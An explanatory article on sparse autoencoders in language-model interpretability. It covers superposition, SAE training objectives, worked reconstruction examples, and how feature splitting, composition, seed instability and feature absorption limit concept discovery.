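# Feature splitting, absorption and reconstruction error in sparse autoencoders, and whether activation decoders recover what is lost

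## What does a sparse autoencoder do, and what counts as discovering a concept?

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and its developers do not choose what those numbers mean. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on these lists. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each list as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge. The method belongs to interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, and it appeals to researchers largely because they can use it without deciding beforehand what to look for. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies of SAEs, whose conclusions about the method's usefulness differ considerably. A newer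 alternative is the activation decoder, a language model that takes the same numbers as input and describes them in ordinary prose.

### Activations and the residual stream

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, called its embedding. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Attention layers copy information between token positions, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers transform the vector at each position separately. Each layer adds its output to the vector it reads, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands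 in large ones. An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer for one token, often a snapshot of the residual stream.

Reading an activation one coordinate at a time reveals little. Rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so there is no reason to expect any single coordinate to mean something in particular. Neurons inside MLP layers are more likely to have individual meanings, because a nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, but they tend to respond to a mixture of unrelated inputs. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

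### Concepts as directions

If concepts do not correspond to single coordinates, they may correspond to directions, meaning fixed combinations of coordinates. This is the linear representation hypothesis. In the best-known example, taking the word vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the idea the form that most interpretability researchers now use. Each feature, a property that the model represents, has its own direction, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength. They found it harder to define a feature. They considered "any function of the input" too loose and "any property that humans understand" too narrow, since a model might represent something that nobody has thought of yet. They settled tentatively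 on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron.

Whether a model represents a concept linearly can depend on how the concept is described. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe the case of OthelloGPT, a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers applied to its activations predicted whether a stone was black or white with only 62–75% accuracy. When researchers relabelled the stones as "mine" and "yours", the same kind of classifier reached 99%.

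Lee and colleagues separate a strong form of the hypothesis, that all features a network uses are directions, from a weak form, that some are. The strong form has known counterexamples, such as the circle in which several language models arrange the days of the week. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformers but finds linear directions a good approximation for some concepts. An SAE needs this approximation to hold more widely, because it can rebuild an activation only from directions. It has to approximate a circle with several directions or leave part of the circle out.

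A model with a few thousand dimensions presumably represents far more than a few thousand concepts. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated it in a toy network that had to fit five features into two dimensions. When all five features were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, where each feature was absent most of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposites. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Overlapping directions cause interference, because one feature looks like a faint trace of its neighbours, but this is rarely a problem for features that rarely occur together. High-dimensional spaces also have room for many features with little overlap, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the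 number of dimensions.

The number of features that fit also depends on how they are read back. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, consider *m* features of which at most *k* are present at once. If any procedure may recover them, on the order of *k* log(*m*/*k*) dimensions are enough. If each feature must be recovered by a single linear readout, on the order of *k*² log *m* dimensions are enough, and they prove that nearly that many are necessary. Both bounds allow an exponential number of features, but doubling the number present at once roughly doubles the required dimensions in the first case and roughly quadruples them in the second. Giving the readout a bias and a nonlinear activation function, which is the form of an SAE's encoder, barely helps. So a model could, in principle, store a feature as a direction that some other procedure could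 recover but an SAE's encoder cannot read cleanly.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation *x* into a list of coefficients *f*, and the decoder turns *f* into a rebuilt activation *x̂*:

f = σ(Ex + c)

x̂ = Df + b

Each entry of *f* belongs to one latent. The latent's row in the matrix *E* controls when it fires, and its column in *D* is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The vectors *b* and *c* are constant offsets, and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. Papers often call latents "features" too, which is unfortunate because we want to find out whether a latent matches a feature of the model.

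An SAE's width is its number of latents. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Some latents go dead, meaning that they stop firing altogether. Gao and colleagues saw this happen to up to 90% of latents without countermeasures, and to 7% of latents in their largest SAE with countermeasures.

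Training usually minimises a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(f)

The first part is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises coefficient lists that are not sparse, and λ sets its weight relative to the first. Researchers measure sparsity by L0, which *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines as the average number of latents active on an input. L0 would also be the natural penalty, but a count changes in jumps and so provides no gradient for training. Early SAEs therefore used L1, the sum of the coefficients' sizes, together with the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. L1 penalises large coefficients as well as numerous ones, so the SAE systematically underestimates how strongly a feature is present.

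TopK avoids this by keeping the K largest coefficients and zeroing the rest, with no penalty. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit across a whole batch, so that some tokens can use more latents than others. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced JumpReLU to SAEs in *Jumping Ahead*. JumpReLU leaves a coefficient unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and zeroes it otherwise. They trained it with an L0 penalty, using an approximate gradient for the thresholds. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses JumpReLU with a separate learned threshold for each latent.

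### A worked example

Take the activation *x* = (3, 2, 1), and suppose that the mean of all activations is zero. The dictionary has four directions for three dimensions:

d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 0.6, 0.8), d₃ = (0, 0.8, −0.6), d₄ = (−0.6, 0, 0.8)

Let the encoder use these same directions, with no offsets. Its dot products with *x* are then 3, 2, 1 and −1. TopK with K = 2 keeps the first two, and the decoder returns

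x̂ = 3d₁ + 2d₂ = (3, 1.2, 1.6)

The reconstruction error is *x* − *x̂* = (0, 0.8, −0.6), whose squared length is 1. Always guessing the mean would give a squared error of 14, the squared length of *x*. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the ratio of these errors, 1/14 or about 0.07, and the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 minus that, about 0.93. For a real SAE, researchers sum both squared errors over many activations before dividing. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) notes that raw squared error varies a lot between layers and models because later layers tend to have longer vectors. The division adjusts for this.

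Other rules give other answers for the same activation:

| Rule | Coefficients | Latents firing | FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no sparsity penalty | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 3 | 1.00 |
| TopK with K = 2, or JumpReLU with threshold 1.5 | 3, 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.93 |
| Best coefficients under an L1 penalty, λ = 2 | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.79 |

In the bottom row, the same two latents fire, but too weakly, because of the L1 side effect. The middle row leaves out exactly d₃, even though that direction is in the dictionary. Under an L0 penalty with λ = 2, leaving out d₃ lowers the loss from 6 (a penalty of 6 and no error) to 5 (a penalty of 4 and an error of 1). This is true whatever d₃ represents, because the loss weighs a direction by its length in the activation, which may not reflect its importance.

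Either half of the loss is easy to satisfy alone. *SAEBench* (2025) includes principal component analysis, a standard way of choosing new axes for data, as a baseline. It reconstructs perfectly, but its L0 is close to the full number of dimensions. At the other extreme, Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every activation with a single latent and have no interesting structure.

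Researchers therefore also replace *x* with *x̂* in the model and measure how much worse it predicts text. The common score, loss recovered, is 0% if the model predicts as badly as it does with *x* replaced by zeros, and 100% if it predicts as well as it does with *x* itself. I would not rely heavily on this score, and neither do Gao and colleagues.

Scoring a reconstruction against replacing the activation with zeros sets a low bar, because zeroing damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" reports a score of 98.2% on this measure for a 16-million-latent dictionary, but with its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

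### Reading a latent

Training produces latents that are numbered but not named, so researchers have to work out what each one responds to. They usually start by collecting the passages on which a latent fires most strongly and looking for what those passages share. Bricken and colleagues closely examined a latent that seemed to respond to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired. That share was 98% for strong firings and 25% for the faintest. In a sample of passages, the latent also did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another Arabic-script latent fired in exactly those places.

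Nobody can do this by hand for millions of latents, so language models now write most of the labels. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3.1 70B forty short passages per latent, with the tokens that activated the latent marked, and asked for a description. They estimated the cost at $200 per million latents. Descriptions based only on the strongest activations tend to be precise but fit only those cases, while descriptions based on an even sample across all activation strengths can be too broad to mean much.

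To check a label, Paulo and colleagues gave it to a second model, which had to pick out the passages that activate the latent from a set that also contained passages that do not. The non-activating passages are essential because they expose labels that are too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An older method gave the label "stop" a high score for this unit, because the label covered every firing and the method hardly penalised false alarms. Lamsiyah and colleagues count a label that rests only on selected activating examples as weak evidence, and ask for near misses and counterexamples before calling it strong. They also point to experiments in which, in several settings, SAEs trained on randomised models got similar aggregate interpretability scores to SAEs trained on real ones, so a good average score does not establish that the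 latents reflect anything the model learned.

Ablation tests a latent's causal effect on the model's output. The researcher sets the latent to zero, runs the rest of the model and compares the result with the original output. When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic-script latent's contribution, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. Some latents can be interpreted only by their effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes words about reputation more likely but follows no simple pattern in the input. Replacing the model's activations with an edited reconstruction also removes the reconstruction error, and that alone can change the output, so Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding the error back and changing only the latent being tested.

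### Detecting a known concept, discovering an unknown one

To build a linear probe, a researcher first picks a concept, then gathers labelled examples with and without it and trains a linear classifier on the activations to tell them apart. With an SAE, the researcher names the directions after the SAE has learned them.

Probes usually detect concepts known in advance better than SAEs do. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, tested how well SAE latents identify a token's first letter and found no SAE in the Gemma Scope collection whose latents matched a probe. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, review two larger comparisons, one with 113 classification tasks and one with 500 concepts, in which SAEs also failed to beat simple baselines. They explain that the SAE learns to approximate the activation, so its latents hold less information than the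 activation itself, which the probe uses.

Peng and colleagues argue that these results do not affect the main use of SAEs. A probe cannot list concepts that nobody thought to label. In one of their examples, a language model writes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". A latent for "rabbit" is active before the model writes any of the second line, which suggests that the model plans its rhyme in advance. A researcher could have trained a probe for "rabbit", but would have needed a reason to. "Unknown" here means only that the researcher could not have specified the answer beforehand, so the concept itself can be familiar.

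Discovery in this sense asks a lot of the dictionary:

- The concept needs a latent of its own, or at least an identifiable group of them.
- The latent has to fire on all the concept's cases. The Arabic-script latent, silent on "al-", falls short.
- The label has to be right, including about the cases where the latent stays silent.
- Little of importance may remain in the reconstruction error, where no latent points to it.

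Peng and colleagues reasonably argue that patchy latents and sloppy labels do limited harm, because once a latent has suggested a concept, researchers can check the concept directly in the data and discard the latent. This check can catch wrong suggestions, but it can't help with a concept that has no latent or lies in the reconstruction error, because nothing suggests that concept. It also fails for negative findings. A claim that a model was not representing deception in some conversation relies on a latent being inactive, and Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against taking that to mean the information is absent.

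An activation decoder takes in the whole vector and has no dictionary, so it does not need a latent for each concept it describes. However, its text can contain claims that the activation does not support.

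## Why does one concept break into many latents as the dictionary grows?

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes on a one-layer model. In the smallest, which had 512 latents, a single latent responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three for base64, and the one with 16,384 had many more. The researchers called this feature splitting, in which a concept represented by a single latent in a small dictionary is divided among several narrower latents in a larger one.

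Of the three base64 latents, one fired mostly on letters and one mostly on digits. The third fired on base64 that encodes ordinary text, which the researchers discovered only by decoding the strings. The letter–digit split also matches a difference in what the model predicts. The tokenizer merges adjacent digits into one token, so a digit token in base64 is almost never followed by another, and the digit latent promotes digits much less than the letter latent does. Another of the researchers' dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context. The 512-latent dictionary had one for "the" in mathematical prose, which promoted words like "denominator" and "remainder". The 16,384-latent dictionary had one for "the" in machine-learning text, which promoted "dataset" and "classifier", and one for "the" in algebra, which promoted "quotient"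 and "subgroup".

### Why narrower latents lower the loss

A small example shows the mechanism. Suppose again that the mean activation is zero, and that base64 letters produce the activation (3, 1) and base64 digits (3, −1). The first coordinate is what all base64 has in common, and the second separates letters from digits. Three dictionaries could handle these tokens:

| Dictionary | Latents firing per token | Squared error | Sum of coefficients |
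|---|---|---|---|
| "base64" | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| "base64", "letter", "digit" | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| "base64 letter", "base64 digit" | 1 | 0 | 3.16 |

The middle row is how a person would probably describe the data. The bottom row reconstructs the data equally well with fewer latents firing and smaller coefficients, so it has a lower loss under both an L0 and an L1 penalty. It also has a lower loss than the top row under L0, and under L1 unless the penalty is very strong (λ above about 6). Its only drawback is that it needs one extra latent, and a large dictionary has room for that. No latent in the bottom row represents base64 in general, even though all of these activations still contain the shared direction.

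Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves a general version of this for dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty. In an optimal dictionary, no latent fires only when some other latent is also firing. A "labrador" latent next to a "dog" latent breaks this rule, whatever the angle between their directions, because every labrador is a dog. Replacing "dog" with one latent per breed satisfies the rule, because the breeds exclude one another. Another way to satisfy it is for the "dog" latent not to fire on labradors, which is feature absorption. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) gives a similar description of splitting, in which the narrow latents together cover roughly the same cases as the broad one and barely overlap, because overlap would reduce sparsity.

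Dorrell's theory concerns an idealised dictionary with no particular encoder, so real SAEs could depart from it. In the GPT-2 Small SAE that Dorrell checked, none of about 14 million pairs of latents broke the rule on the kind of text used in training. An SAE would split a hierarchy even if the model represented it perfectly well, so splitting is not evidence that language models lack general concepts. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) is one of the attempts to avoid splitting by building parents and children into the dictionary.

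### Does splitting come to an end?

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealised set of "true features" that an unlimited dictionary would return, and that smaller dictionaries give a coarser summary of the same set. If so, the choice of dictionary size would matter little.

Dorrell's analysis suggests instead that an unlimited dictionary would be closer to an index of the training data than to a list of true features. If a data point activates two latents, a third latent aligned with that data point could represent it with a lower L1 penalty. With enough latents, one optimal solution therefore gives every data point its own latent. Fewer can suffice when several data points lie along the same ray, or when some lie so close to the constant offset that they need no latent, but nothing in the objective makes the splitting stop at concepts.

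Real dictionaries are far from that limit, but larger ones do use more latents. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) shows this in transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs that predict an MLP layer's output from its input. The number of live latents, those that fire at least once per million tokens, rises almost as fast as the dictionary size. Some of the extra latents could be new concepts, so this does not measure splitting directly. The paper's own method, which decomposes the model's weights instead of its activations, levels off at 6,500 to 7,000 live components however many are available. So some kinds of decomposition can stop growing, although a stable count doesn't establish that the components are the right ones.

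### Counting splits

To measure splitting, a researcher needs to know which latents belong to the same concept. Chanin and colleagues relied on their first-letter task, where the correct answer is always available. They used *k*-sparse probes, which are linear probes restricted to *k* latents:

1. Train a probe on all the latents, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero.
2. Keep the *k* latents with the largest weights and train an ordinary probe on those alone.
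3. Record its F1 score, which combines precision (how many of the tokens it flags are correct) and recall (how many of the correct tokens it flags) and is 1 for a perfect classifier.
4. Repeat with *k* + 1 latents. If F1 rises by more than 0.03, count a split.

In one Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 latents, the score for the letter L rose sharply when the probe used two latents instead of one, while the score for N barely changed. One of the two L latents fired on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and the other on tokens starting with an uppercase "L". Splits were more common in sparser Gemma Scope dictionaries, as expected from the argument about the loss.

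The 0.03 threshold came from inspecting examples, in which real splits raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1. It overlooks small fragments. If a probe already catches 95% of the cases with no false alarms, adding a latent that catches the other 5% raises F1 from 0.974 to 1, a gain of only 0.026, so it doesn't count as a split. Like other methods that rely on probes, the test also works only for concepts chosen in advance.

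Chanin and colleagues did not think the L split was necessarily a problem. Both latents are easy to find, and whether one latent or two is more useful depends on the task. That seems right for letters, but they knew which concept to reassemble and had a probe to check when they had finished.

### Composed latents

Bricken and colleagues noticed that latents can merge as well as divide from one dictionary to the next, so splits do not form a neat tree. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) explain merging with coloured shapes in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. In their example, a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough to describe any coloured shape, with two firing each time, such as "red" and "triangle". With nine latents, one for each combination, only one needs to fire, such as "red triangle". The nine latents add no information,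 but they are sparser, so training for sparsity favours them if the dictionary is large enough. Unlike the labrador example, this kind of merging, called composition, does not require one concept to be a special case of another, since colour and shape can be completely independent.

Optimizing for sparsity encourages composition, but optimizing for a different measure of simplicity can discourage it. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) considers two yes-or-no features, A and B. Separate latents for "only A", "only B" and "both" always give a lower L0 than one latent per feature. But when A and B are nearly uncorrelated, one latent per feature gives a shorter description, measured in the bits needed to record which latents fired. Description length therefore provides a principled rule for when a combination should have its own latent, though ordinary SAE training doesn't follow it.

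### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning a set that is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. They tested completeness by SAE stitching, which moves latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If adding a latent lowers the reconstruction error, it supplies something the smaller dictionary lacked, and they called it a novel latent. If the error rises, the combined dictionary represents the same thing twice. They called these latents reconstruction latents, which have to replace their counterparts in the smaller dictionary instead of being added alongside them.

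"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compares eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. Testing every combination of latents was infeasible, so the paper sorts them by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular. A latent counts as novel if its decoder direction has a similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 (about 43%) were novel compared with the smallest. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure". The most similar latents in the smaller dictionary had a similarity to it of only about 0.3, and that dictionary reconstructed activations unusually badly on text containing the phrase.

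The researchers could move gradually from 768 latents to 12,288 by first adding the novel latents and then swapping in the reconstruction latents. Both changes reduced reconstruction error on average. A wider dictionary therefore covers concepts that the narrower one missed and also splits concepts that the narrower one already had.

### Taking "Einstein" apart

Leask and colleagues tested whether latents can be divided further by training a meta-SAE, an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE. They reconstructed each of the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary from an average of about four meta-latents, out of 2,304. A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system decomposed into meta-latents for mobile phones,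 operating systems and Californian cities.

They then gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the matching latent from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary small SAE. Replacing the meta-latents' directions with the small SAE's and retraining the encoder made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

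This is good evidence that directions in large dictionaries often lie close to combinations of more general ones, but weaker evidence that the general ones are the model's real units. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so nearly half of the variation between latents was left over. It is also trained to favor sparse sums, like the SAE it analyses. A model could represent Einstein as a single concept and still place him near other scientists and other Germans, because similar concepts lead to similar predictions, and the meta-SAE would return much the same list.

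### Same data, different seeds

A canonical set should also be unique, so two training runs should produce the same latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They matched the latents of the two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and the decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two runs shared 42% of their latents for SAEs with 32,000 latents on the small model Pythia 160M, and 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE appeared in none of the others.

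Many, but not all, of the unshared latents were harder to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted well when it fired, yet it had no real counterpart in the other run. Someone who trains only one SAE will miss interpretable latents that another seed would have produced.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and recorded how often each latent of one SAE reappeared in the others, using a looser test that compared only decoder directions. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Around half were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of runs) and a tenth were unstable (at most 5%). The unstable share fell with more training but levelled off near 8%.

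The unstable latents mattered less, since deleting them did little damage to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions, even when the researchers deleted four for every stable one because they fire less often. Their labels mostly described fragments of spelling. Although they did not match one to one across runs, the unstable latents of one run spanned nearly the same subspace as those of another. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 features lay in a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 features almost every time. They also found the plane, but divided it along different directions in each run. So some of the disagreement between seeds comes from dividing the same subspace differently.

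The type of SAE matters as well, as their results for GPT-2 at similar sparsity show:

| SAE type | L0 | FVE | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 9.8% |

Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU dictionaries more stable than TopK ones, and *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports the same. The effect of width is less settled. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement between seeds fell as dictionaries grew. When Gerasimov and colleagues quadrupled the width, the share of unstable latents rose from 6% to 47% at one layer of Pythia 160M but fell from 8% to 5% at one layer of GPT-2.

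### What splitting costs an investigator

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent, which may split into latents for commas, periods and question marks. This leaves no latent for punctuation in general, which may be the category the model uses. A search of the larger dictionary's labels for "punctuation" could then find nothing, even though every label would be accurate.

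It is easy to see what latents for commas and periods have in common, but harder when the concept is abstract. Suppose a model represents deception, and a large dictionary divides it among latents labelled "forged signatures", "exaggerated sales claims" and "excuses for being late". None of the labels mentions deception, so an investigator has to guess that deception links them, and SAEs were meant to make that kind of guess unnecessary. Split latents tend to have similar decoder directions, so grouping latents by direction can help. Composed latents make the grouping ambiguous, because a "red triangle" latent belongs equally with the latents for red things and the latents for triangles.

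Many automated searches score latents one at a time, for instance by how strongly each affects some output. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that when several latents share a concept, each receives only a fraction of the score a single latent would have had. A concept with a large total effect can therefore be missed because none of its latents reaches the cutoff.

### Choosing the granularity

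One reply is that no level of detail is correct in itself. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and using the one that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose similarly describe an SAE's output as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations. Bricken and colleagues suggest starting with a coarse dictionary to see the broad categories, then moving to a finer one for the details, as they did to understand the base64 latents.

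This works well when the investigator has a concept in mind, because labelled examples can show which width captures it best. It helps less with discovery, where there is nothing to test the widths against, and Leask and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not identify the right size for a given task. The same dictionary can also divide common concepts finely and have no latent for rarer ones. Widening it to reach the rarer concepts divides the common ones further, so an investigator who wants broad latents for common concepts as well as latents for rare ones has to train several dictionaries and work out how their latents correspond.

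## Why does a general latent fail to fire on some of its own cases?

When a dictionary splits a concept, the general latent sometimes disappears, as "base64" did in the earlier example. Sometimes it stays but fails to fire on some of its own cases, as the Arabic-script latent did on "al-". Chanin and colleagues call this second pattern feature absorption. It happens because a more specific latent fires on those cases and supplies the general direction as well. They trace the effect to the sparsity penalty and demonstrate it first in a toy model small enough to check by hand.

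### The arithmetic of a hole

The toy model has four features, each a unit vector in a 50-dimensional space and perpendicular to the others. An activation is the sum of the features present. One feature, the parent, is present in 25% of activations, and each of the others in 5%. When the four occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. Chanin and colleagues then made one of the rarer features, the child, occur only when the parent did. They kept its overall frequency at 5% and changed nothing else. The SAE still recovered the two unrelated features, but the latents for the parent and the child changed.

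Call the two directions p and c. The parent now appears alone in 20% of activations and with the child in 5%. Two different dictionaries can rebuild all of these activations perfectly:

| | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Directions of the two latents | p and c | p and p + c |
| Firing when the parent is alone (20%) | parent latent | parent latent |
| Firing when both are present (5%) | both latents | child latent only |
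| Expected L0 from these two latents | 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30 | 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.25 |
| Recall of the parent latent | 100% | 80% |

The trained SAE learned the dictionary on the right. Its parent latent has the correct direction and never fires without the parent, so its precision is perfect. But it misses a fifth of the parent's cases, all of them cases where the child is also present. It misses them because its encoder row is p − c, which has a dot product of 1 with p and 0 with p + c.

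An L1 penalty also favours the dictionary with absorption, though by a smaller margin. SAEs trained with L1 usually keep every decoder direction at length 1, because otherwise an SAE could lower the penalty just by shrinking its coefficients and lengthening its directions. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) includes this constraint in the standard objective. The vector p + c has length √2, so the child latent needs a coefficient of about 1.41 to rebuild it. The expected L1 is then 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1.41, or about 0.27, compared with 0.30 without absorption.

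In this example, absorption improves sparsity more when the child feature is more common. The general latent is therefore likely to miss frequent, distinctive subcases, which are also the most likely to have their own latents.

### The proof and its limits

Chanin and colleagues prove that the loss falls steadily on the way from the first dictionary to the second. They use a number δ that runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

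- The parent latent has encoder row p − δc and decoder direction p.
- The child latent has encoder row c and decoder direction c + δp.

When only the parent is present, the coefficients are 1 and 0, and the reconstruction is p. When both are present, they are 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is (1 − δ)p + (c + δp), which is p + c again. The reconstruction error is therefore zero for every δ. If q is the share of activations with both features and r the share with the parent alone, the expected L1 is

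(2 − δ)·q + r

This total falls as δ rises whenever q is above zero, so absorption lowers it for any child that ever occurs. With the toy frequencies, it falls from 0.30 to 0.25. The proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer than 1. If the length is fixed at 1, the child's coefficient becomes √(1 + δ²), and the total still falls all the way to δ = 1, but it ends at 0.27. An L0 penalty drops only when δ reaches 1, because the parent latent counts as firing until then.

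The proof compares dictionaries within one family, so it does not establish that full absorption is the best possible solution or that training will reach it. Dorrell's theorem, under which no latent in an optimal dictionary fires only alongside another, partly addresses whether full absorption is optimal. Whether training reaches it is harder to establish. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained SAEs on artificial data with 256 known features in 64 dimensions, some of them in parent–child pairs. For a single such pair, the best dictionary is known to have one direction for the parent and one for the sum, as in the toy model. Yet no such merged direction appeared in any of the 200 SAEs trained under a fixed protocol or the 3,300 trained with a faster optimiser. None recovered the full set of true features either, although reconstruction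 under the fixed protocol was nearly perfect.

This is a useful warning about theories that describe only the best possible dictionary, but it is weaker evidence about the SAEs that researchers use. In the 200 protocol runs, the sparsity penalty had barely made the codes sparse, and between a quarter and a half of all latents fired on a typical input. In the Gemma Scope dictionary discussed below, only about 59 of some 16,000 latents fire.

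### When the hierarchy is less tidy

Real features vary in strength, and Chanin and colleagues tested what this does to absorption. They let the parent's strength vary slightly while the child's stayed at 1. The SAE again learned a merged latent, but the parent latent no longer went completely silent:

| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
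| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The merged latent adds p and c in a fixed proportion, and here it supplies roughly 0.78 of p. The parent latent fires weakly to supply the rest, which Chanin and colleagues call partial absorption. When the merged latent supplies all of p, the parent latent does not fire.

Absorption also occurred when the hierarchy had exceptions. In a run where 5% of the child's appearances came without the parent, the parent latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both were present. Removing the L1 penalty did not prevent absorption either, since a BatchTopK SAE showed it clearly in a version with twelve features. Merging the parent into the child frees a place among the active latents that the SAE can use to reduce error elsewhere.

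### "Short" starts with S

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real language model, Gemma 2 2B, using the first-letter task. Each prompt contained a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word. They read the activation at the new word's token. To measure how strongly the model favoured the correct letter, they took that letter's logit (the model's raw score for it) and subtracted the average logit of the other letters. When they ran an SAE inside the model, they added the reconstruction error back.

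In one Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3, latent 6510 looks like a detector for tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. In one prompt, it fired on every S word except "short", although a linear probe classified that token correctly and the model can spell the word. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short" such as "SHORT", fired on that token instead.

The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the similarity of latent 6510. This is still well above the similarity of about 0.02 that is typical of two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space. Latent 1085 also fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on its own tokens, so it adds roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction as latent 6510 does on those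 tokens.

Ablation confirmed that the model uses this contribution. Setting latent 1085 to zero lowered the score for the correct letter by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect of less than 0.5. When the researchers removed only the "starts with S" component from latent 1085's direction and repeated the ablation, the large effect disappeared. So the model's prediction that "short" starts with S depended on a small component of a latent that people would label "short".

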